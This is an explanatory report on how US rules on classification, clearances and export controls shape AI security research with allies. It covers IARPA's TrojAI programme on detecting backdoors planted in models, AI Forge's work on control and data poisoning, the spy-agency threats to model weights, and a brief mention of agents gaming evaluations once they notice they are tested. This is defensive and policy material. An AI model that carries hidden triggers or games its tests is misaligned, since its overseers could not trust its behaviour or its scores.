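# Classified and unclassified research with allies on sensitive AI questions

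## What makes AI research classified, controlled or open

Governments test AI models for abilities relevant to national security, such as breaking into computer networks or giving useful advice on weapons, and many want to do this research with allies. A sensitive AI question is one whose answer, data or methods could harm national security if disclosed. A government can classify the work, so that only vetted people see it, control it by leaving it unclassified but restricting by law who may take part, or keep it open and let researchers publish.

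Whether AI research is classified, controlled or open largely determines whether a British or Japanese researcher can join an American project. American rules matter most because most of the leading AI developers are American, and allies who want to join must work within US law. Three kinds of barrier are easy to confuse. Classification is an official's decision about a piece of information, export control is a body of law about transferring technology to foreigners, and a company's refusal to let an outsider use its model may be just a business choice.

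### Who classifies, and on what test

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows an official to classify information only if four conditions are met. First, the official must have "original classification authority", which is held by the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and officials to whom they delegate it. Second, the US government must own or control the information, or have had it produced. Third, the information must fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources and methods, the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. Fourth, the official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage.

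The classification level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information should leave it unclassified, and one who is unsure of the level should choose the lower one. Officials may not classify basic research unless it clearly relates to national security.

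Most people who mark a document secret never apply this test themselves. Anyone who summarises or takes extracts from a classified document must copy its marking into the new text, so an AI paper that uses material from one secret report becomes partly secret too. Officials may also classify a compilation of harmless facts if together they reveal a connection that meets the test and that no single fact reveals. An AI model that gathers public material for a government laboratory could plausibly produce such a compilation by accident.

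The ownership condition matters a good deal for AI because private companies do most of the frontier work. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that officials could classify private AI research only if Congress passed a new law, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, which made sensitive nuclear research secret. Even then, they expect courts to treat the scheme as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. American courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher favor classifying dangerous AI research, which makes their legal doubts somewhat more credible. For now, classification mostly covers work that companies do for the government or with government information.

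### Clearances, need to know and foreign nationals

A person may see classified information once a government agency has found them eligible (granted them a security clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a "need to know". *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995) defines "need to know" as a decision by someone who already holds the information that the recipient requires it for a lawful government task. A Top Secret clearance alone therefore does not entitle anyone to read a Top Secret paper. A cleared researcher who suspects that another team's result is relevant to her own may not read it until its holder agrees that her work requires it.

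To grant a clearance, officials examine a person's history for loyalty to the United States, honesty, discretion and freedom from conflicting allegiances. They must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, the opposite of how the classification test treats doubt. In *Leveraging Expertise from the Full U.S. S&T Ecosystem*, a National Academies committee put the typical wait for a clearance at 18 months or more, and noted that intelligence agencies generally require a higher clearance than much other government work does.

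Ordinarily, only US citizens can qualify for a security clearance, largely because the standard requires loyalty to one country and a past that American investigators can check. A narrow exception allows an agency to use foreign employees with special expertise when it has compelling reasons. *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles vetting for defence contractors, describes how the exception works. The foreign employee receives a Limited Access Authorization, which is not a clearance. It goes no higher than Secret, covers one programme and ends when the programme does. The employer must first obtain an official decision to disclose the information, or an export licence. The employee cannot see information supplied by another government unless that government consents in writing. Under the 1995 order, the employee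 can also see only information that the US government would release to his or her own country, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of his or her life.

Through a separate process, a citizen of a NATO member country who works for a cleared American firm can see NATO's classified information for a specific NATO contract once their own government has confirmed their clearance.

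These routes are for individuals. Allied governments mostly receive American secrets when an agency releases information to them and their own cleared staff read it. The best-known group that shares secrets this way is the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The marking NOFORN, short for "no foreign nationals", forbids release to any foreign national, allies included, so even a British official with the highest UK clearance may not read a NOFORN document.

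### Restricted without being secret

Controlled unclassified research is work that is not classified but that the law still restricts through export controls or handling rules. Two sets of American export rules matter. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern the sharing of defence articles and technical data with foreigners. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover a wider range of goods and technology, including much that has civilian uses. According to a guide on Mondaq, the State Department runs ITAR and the Commerce Department runs EAR.

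The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States (*Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons*, 2024). The law treats the release, which can happen in a conversation at a whiteboard, as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The employer needs permission beforehand if the rules would require a licence to send the same technology to that country. The definition does not cover object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. It also excludes releases to permanent residents or citizens of the United States, according to the bureau's *Deemed exports* page.

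ITAR is stricter about nationality. It treats a release as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, and to any country of permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* page notes that ITAR does not use the term "deemed export" in quite the same way, although it restricts similar releases.

Suppose an engineer grew up in Iran, later became British and now works in Boston on a visa. Sharing technology covered by the Commerce Department's rules with her counts as an export to the United Kingdom, while sharing ITAR technical data with her counts as an export to both the United Kingdom and Iran. An agreement that opens a project "to British researchers" may therefore exclude some of them.

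### The 1985 policy on fundamental research

American universities work largely outside these controls because of a Cold War directive. In the early 1980s, officials in Washington worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting American science from open journals and campuses. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to this.

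President Reagan set out federal policy on fundamental research in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Fundamental research here means basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary work or product development. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the mechanism is classification. Agencies are supposed to decide whether classification is appropriate before they award a grant. If they leave the work unclassified, they may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

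So under the policy, research is either secret or open, with very little in between. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), the framework has largely persisted. But it applies to federally funded work at universities and laboratories, so it doesn't cover a company that trains models with its own money. Its final clause also leaves room for export controls, because they rest on statutes. An early article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

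Export law has its own version of the policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes results that researchers intend to publish from the Commerce Department's controls, but not controlled technology they are given to do the research. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California, warns its staff that a project loses this exclusion if it accepts a sponsor's right to approve publications or limits on the team's citizenship. This is a problem for unclassified research open only to allies, because a rule that admits Britons and Australians but nobody else is a citizenship limit.

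Scientists have mostly defended the 1985 policy. *Reclaiming the Future* (Aiken, Jensen and colleagues, 2025), written for the Computing Research Association, asks Congress to reaffirm it and oppose any new category of "sensitive but not classified" research. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded in 2024 that the policy's principles still held. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, JASON also observed that commercial innovation now matters more to military strength than it did in 1985 and that academic research has moved closer to commercial use. Both observations fit AI well, and neither supports keeping the policy unchanged.

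The government has also added a layer it calls research security, which focuses on people and their connections. Researchers must disclose foreign ties, which agencies then check. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) reports that a White House strategy of August 2026 calls for automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects. Attracting "top-tier global talent" is also a goal of the strategy. Foreign members of a project can thus face considerable scrutiny even if the project is neither classified nor export-controlled.

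### Where the work happens

Intelligence agencies do much of their research in secret, but they also pay for open work. IARPA, the research-funding arm of the US intelligence community, sponsors programmes whose results are openly published. National laboratories and federally funded research centres, which outside organisations generally run under long-term government arrangements, can do both classified and open research. The National Academies committee reports that their joint projects with intelligence agencies generally concern classified problems. Universities vary in the work they accept. Berkeley does no classified research, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and codes, has long funded unclassified work there. The University of Maryland hosts a centre devoted mainly to intelligence problems. The newest type of institution is the civilian AI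 institute, a government body that tests advanced models but is not part of an intelligence service. The main examples are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### An example: could this model help someone attack a power grid?

An American team and a British team trying to answer this question about a new model would soon find that it involves several questions, which the rules treat differently.

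The teams can begin by testing general skill. They build a simulated network for an invented electricity company, give it publicly documented flaws, and record how far the model gets towards cutting the power. This is an unclassified analogue, an openly publishable problem that shares the technical structure of a secret one. A university could run the test with British colleagues on a federal grant under the 1985 policy and publish the scores. The work would become controlled if the simulation relied on export-controlled software or if the model were off limits to foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how two Anthropic models became off limits to foreigners after a government directive. The simulation's weakness is that only someone who knows a real grid can tell how closely it resembles one.

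Knowledge of real grids is harder to share. The vulnerabilities of infrastructure are one of the eight categories in the classification order, so a government survey of which substations would fail first could well be Secret. Under the compilation rule, a dossier that government analysts put together from public maps and equipment manuals could also be classified. The government cannot simply classify a private utility's own drawings, because it neither made nor controls them, but the utility is unlikely to want to publish them and other handling rules may apply. A British team studying a British grid under British rules could face the same difficulty in sharing its findings with the Americans.

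Information about what adversaries are already doing is the most likely to stay secret. If an agency knows that a foreign service has been probing grid operators, it may have learned this from a human source or an intercepted message, and the order expressly protects sources and methods. The information may also have come from an ally, in which case, under the order, unauthorised disclosure is presumed to cause damage. An agency can sometimes publish a warning without revealing how it learned of the threat, and a researcher could use the warning to choose realistic tests but would have to trust the agency that the threat is real.

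The status of a research finding depends heavily on who produced it. Suppose a test shows that a model can take a novice most of the way to causing a blackout. A university that ran the test with its own money and its own simulation could in principle publish the result, while a government team that ran nearly the same test might not be able to. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, creates a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold for special treatment. Officials are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention allied governments.

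A joint report on this work need not be entirely classified. The 2009 order directs officials, where practicable, to put classified material in a separate addendum when there is only a small amount of it, and leave the rest of the document unclassified. The American and British teams could publish their simulation results and keep the details of real substations in the addendum. The addendum's marking would determine whether the British team could read it.

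### Three positions

Some people want governments to study sensitive AI questions mainly in unclassified institutions that researchers from allied countries can join. Others want the work done through classified channels and shared among a few allies who already trust one another with secrets. Still others favour civilian AI institutes that do most of their work in the open and keep a team with security clearances for the part that needs secret information.

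They disagree partly about how much of a question like the one about the grid requires secret information. They also disagree about how badly NOFORN markings and ITAR licences delay work between allies, whether unclassified research stays open to those allies in practice, and whether openness attracts talented people whom a classified programme would lose.

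## The case for unclassified institutions open to allies

People who want governments to study sensitive AI questions in unclassified institutions start from the premise that research can matter to national security without being secret. Scientists from American national laboratories and universities made the same point at a workshop two decades ago. According to the National Research Council's *National Laboratories and Universities* (2005), a "significant portion of research relevant to national security challenges is actually unclassified".

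The argument is that much of the work on a sensitive question is ordinary science, so people without clearances can do it. Open work also gets criticism and ideas from outsiders, which secret work mostly can't get. Because no secrets are shared, a researcher from an allied country can take part without a clearance or an official's decision to release information to her government.

In the power-grid example, most of the work would go into problems familiar to any computer science department, such as how many attempts to allow the model and how to tell skill from luck.

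Jill Trewhella, one of the speakers, made most of the workshop's argument about peer review. Open research is vetted twice, first when scientists compete for grants and again when reviewers read the results before publication. Classified work can't be vetted in the same way, because so few people may read it. Trewhella wanted scientists who work in secret to compete and publish in the open as well, so that outsiders could vet their basic ideas before anyone took them into a classified programme. Her argument applies well to AI testing, because testers can easily misjudge a model, for instance by giving it poor tools or by asking questions whose answers were in its training data. Such mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed if only a dozen people can read the results.

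The supporting evidence is thin, though. The National Research Council was summarising what participants said, and its main example is high-pressure physics and chemistry. David Mao of the Carnegie Institution said that universities in that field had helped defence programmes without doing any classified work. Trewhella argued for open research alongside secret research, with firm barriers between them, which equally supports the case for civilian institutes with a cleared team.

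### How IARPA turns a secret problem into an open one

The main working example is IARPA (the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity), created in 2006. Much of the public account of its method comes from Jason Matheny, who became director in 2015 and often explained it to reporters. He was promoting his own agency, so the successes he reported call for some caution.

A programme begins with the agencies that have the problem. Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* reports that Matheny often visited agencies to ask for their top five technology problems, and that he involved the relevant agencies early in planning so that a project would be useful to them as well as interesting.

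IARPA then tries "to find an analogy for an intelligence problem that is de-classified," Matheny told reporters, as quoted by Defense Daily. If an agency needs software that can identify terrorist activity in videos, IARPA might ask researchers for software that can identify break-dancing. Both tasks require software to work out what people are doing from the video itself.

In *IARPA's New Director Wants You to Surprise Him*, Matheny explained to Harbert that Google searched the labels attached to videos. This didn't help find suicide bombers' farewell messages, because the people who post them don't want strangers to find them. IARPA's Aladdin Video programme therefore funded methods that index a video by its content, which commercial video search didn't do at the time. These methods could recognise a baseball game or a traffic jam without any labels. Videos of baseball games aren't secret,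 so researchers can publish such a method, and an agency can later apply it to the videos it cares about.

IARPA then had several teams compete on the same problem. It gave them the same technical goals, usually at least a tenfold improvement on the best existing technology, and decided every six months whether to keep funding them. It also ran contests with prizes of $10,000 to $1 million, which anyone could enter without going through federal contracting. Inventors kept their intellectual property, because Matheny had found that asking for it put off the small companies he most wanted to attract.

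Independent evaluators measure the results. Government Executive reported that testing and evaluation took up a quarter of IARPA's budget in 2017. In a forecasting programme from 2010 to 2015, more than 20,000 people made over two million predictions about events such as elections and wars. IARPA scored the predictions against what happened. Matheny told Harbert that it found ways of combining them that were more accurate than any single forecaster. Forecasting suits this method unusually well because the questions and answers were public, yet an intelligence agency could use the same technique on questions it would never publish.

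In the last step, the hand-over, agencies can buy the technology from its inventor or build their own version from the same scientific principles, and then apply it in secret. Matheny put the rate of successful transfers at 70 per cent, but thought it should be nearer 50 because so much success suggested that IARPA was choosing problems that were too easy.

### Hidden flaws in AI models

IARPA has also applied the method to the security of AI itself. A trojan, or backdoor, is a flaw that someone hides in a model so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. For example, an attacker might tamper with the training data of software that detects network intruders, so that it ignores any traffic containing a certain pattern. An intelligence agency could have good reason to keep secret which models it uses and what it has found in them. But how to detect trojans in general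 is a research question like any other, and in 2019 IARPA invited outside teams to work on it in a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the agency's own account of the results.

The testers were separate from the competitors and came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. The programme used models with deliberately planted triggers, and tested the competing detectors on data the teams had not seen. NIST hosted a public leaderboard, and IARPA released data sets so that researchers outside the programme could try their own methods.

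Two approaches to detecting trojans emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but works much less well on large models, where a trojan's traces are too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards to find the trigger that sets the trojan off. It needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

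The teams also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to identify cows by the grass, and an attacker could exploit that. Some of the programme's methods helped find and fix these accidental flaws, which is useful to people well outside the intelligence agencies. Nobody found a way to remove a trojan with certainty, and Reese and colleagues regard detection in large language models as unsolved.

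TrojAI was open to allies mostly in that they could download its data and read its papers, which has some value but falls well short of joint research. Reese and colleagues call the open approach a "hallmark" of IARPA's strategy and report that researchers around the world used the data sets. They also admit that they had hoped to engage the wider research community more than they did. Apart from Arm, the British chip designer, the competing teams they list came from American institutions.

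### IARPA's foreign partners, then and now

Foreign participation in IARPA's work as a whole has been wider. Government Executive, paraphrasing Matheny, reported that in 2017 its managers worked with about 500 universities and businesses in a dozen countries. This suggests that an intelligence agency can fund foreign researchers on a considerable scale if it keeps the work unclassified. But the figure is nearly a decade old, and it doesn't show how many of the 500 were outside the United States or how many worked on AI.

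In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, IARPA's parent body, announced that it would cut its workforce by 40 per cent and its annual budget by more than $700 million (Tucker and Madhani, 2025, *Gabbard announces 40% cut to workforce at key U.S. intelligence office*). It is hard to tell how much of this fell on IARPA because, as Defense Daily noted when Matheny ran the agency, its budget is classified even though most of its work is not.

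IARPA is still running. It drew more than 550 people to a briefing for potential bidders in January 2026, and in April it opened five new AI programmes (IARPA, 2026). Some of them would have fitted easily into the older portfolio. One aims to use a video's sounds and images to work out where it was filmed (Smith, 2026, *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*). But IARPA's emphasis has shifted towards industry and quick delivery of tools that agencies can use. Quick delivery may leave less room for the slow, published research that foreign universities are best placed to join.

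A foreign university can still approach the agency. This summer IARPA opened an online marketplace where companies, universities and individuals pitch their technology to American agencies in short videos. According to IARPA (2026), foreign universities and research institutions may take part if the export laws of both countries allow it, and every pitch must be unclassified and free of export-controlled or otherwise restricted information. IARPA's (2026) full terms, which took effect on 1 August, also require applicants to declare any foreign ownership or control. The marketplace is mainly for selling to the intelligence agencies, and a good pitch does not guarantee a contract.

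### A proposal for an institute that allies would share

IARPA exists to serve American agencies, so foreign researchers join on American terms. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, proposed a more equal arrangement. Its *A Favorable International Technology Order* outlines a Multilateral AI Research Institute that the United States would found with its allies. The United States would provide the site and pay the start-up costs, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, would be the lead agency. Foreign researchers could come on existing visas for exchange visitors and people of extraordinary ability.

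Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford turned the outline into a detailed plan in 2022, in *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*. They wanted an established American research university to host the institute and run it day to day. Governments would join by signing a founding agreement and contributing money, equipment, data or staff according to their means. They didn't prescribe a list of members, but they named nine countries with which the United States already worked closely: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They advised starting with a small group, since consulting too many governments at once would slow the negotiations.

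The founding agreement would settle issues that tend to delay joint projects, such as who owns inventions, how researchers share data and what security checks they undergo. Member governments would choose the broad priorities together, and an independent academic committee would pick the projects. This would give allies a say in the research, unlike a prize contest or a public data set.

Zhang and colleagues expected the institute's research to be unclassified, and they acknowledged that this might keep the United States and its allies from working together on certain questions. But they thought having no classified information on site could be "a net positive", because the institute could then admit people without American clearance who had disclosed their foreign ties and passed a lighter review. It could therefore draw on the best researchers in every member country.

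They also considered making the institute a federally funded research centre. Such centres get stable funding and privileged access to government data, but foreign researchers might not be allowed to see that data, so the institute would have to give its staff different levels of access. This suggests that an institute would struggle to treat allies as equals while depending on data that only Americans can see. The group preferred to start with a more flexible NSF agreement, partly because it would be quicker to set up.

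As evidence that foreign partners improve research, Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which examined publications from 2010 to 2019. Papers with authors from several countries were more likely to be highly cited, and those involving four or more countries did best. This may be partly because strong researchers attract foreign partners more easily, and a highly cited paper isn't necessarily correct.

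A bigger limitation is that the institute's agenda mostly left out sensitive questions. The Stanford group proposed basic and applied AI research, along with work on AI governance and technologies that protect privacy. If the institute had succeeded, it would have shown that allies can run an AI laboratory together, but not that they can study cyberattacks or weapons in one. The institute also still needed authorisation and money from Congress when the group published its plan in May 2022, so the plan offers a design to learn from but no results.

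### AI Forge

AI Forge, a current American programme, comes closer to sensitive questions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is running it with NSF and CAISI to bring universities into AI research for national security. The programme's research agenda of June 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge*, is based on the view that companies neglect some problems that matter to soldiers and spies because solving them brings no quick profit. Universities could work on these problems but often lack computing power and advanced models, so the programme will give their researchers access to both. Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the problems at a workshop in January 2026.

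The programme covers interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a model to what its operators intend) and adversarial robustness (making it withstand deliberate attack). Several of the problems are already close to unclassified analogues. One is to build a secure enclosure for an AI agent that works across classification levels, so that it can't leak information from one level to another. A university could presumably do much of this with invented documents and markings. Another is to make a model resilient when an attacker has poisoned some of its training data, which follows naturally from TrojAI.

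It is much less clear whether allies can join. DARPA describes AI Forge as a "national partnership" and wants to mobilise "the nation's top academic talent", but the agenda does not mention foreign nationals or institutions in allied countries. DARPA has released the agenda publicly without restriction, so a researcher in Toronto can read the problems and work on them with her own funding. She would have to meet the programme's eligibility rules to join a funded team, and she might also have to meet the companies' conditions to use their models. A Canadian already working at an American university is probably in a better position because of the 1985 policy on fundamental research. So far, AI Forge is better evidence that sensitive problems can be given to universities in unclassified form than that allies will get to work on them.

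### What an analogue can leave out

The main objection to IARPA's method is that an analogue may omit the feature that makes the real problem hard. People planning an attack try not to be noticed and may change their behaviour once they learn how the software works, whereas break-dancers want people to watch them and don't change their moves to fool software. An agency may also have only a handful of examples of what it is looking for, while baseball videos are plentiful. A method could therefore do very well on the public task and fail on the secret one, and researchers who had seen only the public task wouldn't know why.

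TrojAI gives this objection some support. Reese and colleagues found that a technique that detected trojans in one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed in another, such as language processing, and that the teams had to do significant work to adapt. We therefore can't assume that methods developed on public problems will transfer well to secret ones. DARPA similarly argues that today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how an AI agent will perform in the real world, partly because a capable agent may learn that it is being tested and game the result.

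Defenders of the method can reasonably reply that the agencies help plan each programme, so they can object early if the analogue is too far from their problem. The agencies also test the finished tool on their own data before relying on it, so a bad analogue would waste time and money but shouldn't leave them with a false belief. Researchers can often restore a missing feature. If the trouble is that break-dancers don't hide, IARPA could pay a second team to disguise the dancing. DARPA proposes similar tests for AI agents, which would change as the agents improve and disrupt their surroundings without warning.

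Matheny's transfer rate of 70 per cent also suggests that the analogues were often close enough. But the figure is his own, and it measures how often agencies took up the results, not how well the tools worked afterwards. IARPA could also choose problems that had good analogues, and it didn't insist on openness where that would do harm. Matheny told Federal News Network that publishing is safe when the enemy is something like disease or instability, which can't make use of published research, but that IARPA has to classify research when publication is a concern.

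The reply is weaker in two situations. The first is when researchers need to restore a missing feature to an analogue, because someone has to tell them what is missing, and that may be the secret. The second is when the request itself can reveal a concern. An agency that asks a university to test models against one particular kind of industrial controller has revealed something about what it fears.

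IARPA's best-known successes are tools, which an agency can check by trying them on real cases. Answering many sensitive AI questions requires a measurement instead, such as how much a model would help a novice cause a blackout. An open test on an invented grid can show both Americans and allies that one model is more capable than another. But to check the score, someone with access to a real grid's details would have to repeat part of the test, and uncleared colleagues from allied countries could not take part in that.

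## The case for classified work in a small circle of allies

People who favour classified research start with the part of the grid test that only someone with access to a real grid's details can check. They think this part matters most because a government needs to know what a model could do to an actual network. They would build the project around people who are allowed to see those details, then bring in a few allies whose staff can also hold clearances.

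One argument for classified work is that some findings are themselves instructions for causing harm. Suppose an American and British team finds that a model can break into a widely used industrial controller. To convince other scientists, the team has to describe the flaw, the tools it gave the model and the steps the model took, which a reader could use to repeat the attack. The team could publish only the score, but then outsiders couldn't check it, and open research would lose one of its main advantages. Testing the model on an invented controller would only partly solve the problem. A method that works on a close imitation may well work on the original, so the results become riskier to publish as the imitation gets more realistic.

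A government also can't judge from test results alone how worried to be. Suppose a model can bring a novice up to the level of a competent amateur hacker. This is alarming if some hostile group wants to attack a power grid and lacks only the skill, but it matters much less if every such group already employs good hackers. Intelligence agencies are the most likely to know which is true, but they often can't tell a university.

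The third argument is that whatever an open institute learns, an adversary learns too. Researchers in Moscow can read a published paper on the same day as researchers in London. Even published failures help a rival, who can skip the approaches that didn't work. An open institute also holds material it doesn't intend to publish, such as unreleased models and unfinished results, and it will probably guard this material less well than an intelligence agency would.

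The United States can do classified work with allies. A cleared Australian official can read some American secrets that an uncleared professor at Stanford can't. Someone who wants the whole grid question answered could therefore reasonably prefer five cleared allies to thirty uncleared ones. Those five allies might also benefit more from this arrangement than from an open institute, since their staff could see the survey of real substations as well as the simulation.

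### Belfield's allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies that would train the most advanced AI models. Belfield is mainly interested in who builds these models, but his partnership would also test them before, during and after training, so it would have to answer many sensitive questions.

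Belfield's circle of allies is wider than the Five Eyes and could include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries, such as the Netherlands and France, along with the leading AI and chip companies. He argues that inviting them would serve American interests. Allies could share the cost of computing, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They also have things the United States needs, including Taiwan's chip factories, the Dutch machines that chip factories depend on, and AI researchers in Britain and Canada. He adds that having to explain the project to several governments would make a reckless secret decision less likely.

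Allies would have less say than the United States. The computing clusters would be inside the United States, and the American national security community would run their physical, cyber and personnel security. Belfield expects that the US government would notify and consult its allies but make the final decisions. The allies' leverage would come from the terms they negotiated before joining and from their freedom to leave and take their money and resources with them.

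In return, they would get access to the finished models. Users in member countries might send queries to a model that stayed in the United States. Alternatively, the partnership could transfer the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to a licensed company or agency in each country, which could adapt the model for local users. Someone would have to monitor the licence holders to make sure they didn't copy the weights or train the model to do something dangerous. Belfield's closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies joined at one of three tiers. A country's tier reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received and how early it got the aircraft. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

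Belfield compares his partnership with a purely American project and a purely private one on seven properties. He ranks the partnership first on five, including safety and legitimacy, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he doesn't claim to settle the debate. He ranks the partnership second on security, behind the American project, so he accepts that including allies makes a project less secure. He acknowledges the troubling precedent of Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who spied for the Soviet Union inside the wartime atomic bomb project, though several Americans did the same.

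Belfield also acknowledges that strict security would hamper the research. Many government facilities employ only citizens, and some only people born in the country. Officials look into employees' finances, sex lives and drug use, and may have to approve trips to conferences abroad. People often work in cramped, windowless rooms and can't bring in their own phones or use ordinary tools such as Slack and Zoom. Belfield expects such rules to "severely impact recruitment and retention, and the speed of R&D". He also warns that secrecy stifles debate about facts, and blames it in part for Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", which encouraged arms racing. His suggested remedies are a culture of internal argument, protection for whistleblowers, and oversight by Congress and the courts.

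The citizenship rules are especially awkward for an allied project. If the American agencies in charge of security applied them as usual, they might bar a Dutch engineer from a building that her own government had helped pay for.

### Secure facilities for the most sensitive work

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) considers an American AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It suggests housing the most sensitive work in data centres modelled on Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the sealed rooms and buildings where American officials handle highly classified material. SCIFs have thick walls, armed guards and computers with no connection to outside networks, and few people can enter more than one working area.

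The case for a secure site is that anyone with unrestricted access to a model's weights can easily copy them. The think tank RAND has set out five levels of security for AI models, and the highest is meant to stop the world's best spy agencies, which can put more than 1,000 people on a job. Such an agency could hack the project's network, recruit an insider, tamper with hardware in transit and measure the building's power use for clues about the model, all at the same time. According to Belfield, AI companies in 2024 did not meet even the third level.

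Staffing would be difficult. Clearances take a long time, and the project might be unable to clear many of the people it wanted, because by one measure nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. Others wouldn't apply. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup rather than live in rural North Dakota.

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, replied that most people in an AI laboratory don't need to read the weights of the best model directly. Only the small groups who do would have to follow the strictest rules. This makes the case for secure facilities much stronger, because the project could hire most of its staff normally. In the grid example, a few cleared Americans and Britons could work with the substation survey in a sealed room while their colleagues built the simulation outside it.

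Secure facilities are less useful once a company has released a model. Nevo said that nobody has a reliable way to stop outsiders from extracting sensitive information, including the weights, from an AI system that is online. A rival also doesn't need to steal a model it can use. It could build its own imitation grid and run much the same test, so keeping the American and British result secret would mostly just delay the rival.

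### Executive Order 14409

The United States already has a classified process for one sensitive area, cyber testing. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop the tests and a voluntary framework for companies.

A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if the NSA's director places it above the threshold. A participating company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing would qualify. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive the model. The company and the government then choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure.

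Any AI developer may decline to join, because the order expressly rules out a compulsory licence. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that this could leave gaps if major companies stay away. The public knows little about who has joined. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials had gone through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

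There are good reasons to keep such tests secret. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, which would inflate its score. Adversaries could also learn from a published threshold what level of skill worries the NSA. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. If this worked, classified research would get some of the scrutiny its critics say it lacks, though from a few American institutions.

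The order doesn't mention allies. An allied government might qualify as a trusted partner, but the order gives no criteria, and the White House does not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would be eligible. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would at least let allies see whether they qualify. The NSA may also be sharing its results with its Five Eyes counterparts through the usual intelligence channels, and outsiders wouldn't necessarily know.

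Events in September suggest that the US administration wants to see new models before its allies do. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it was released. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

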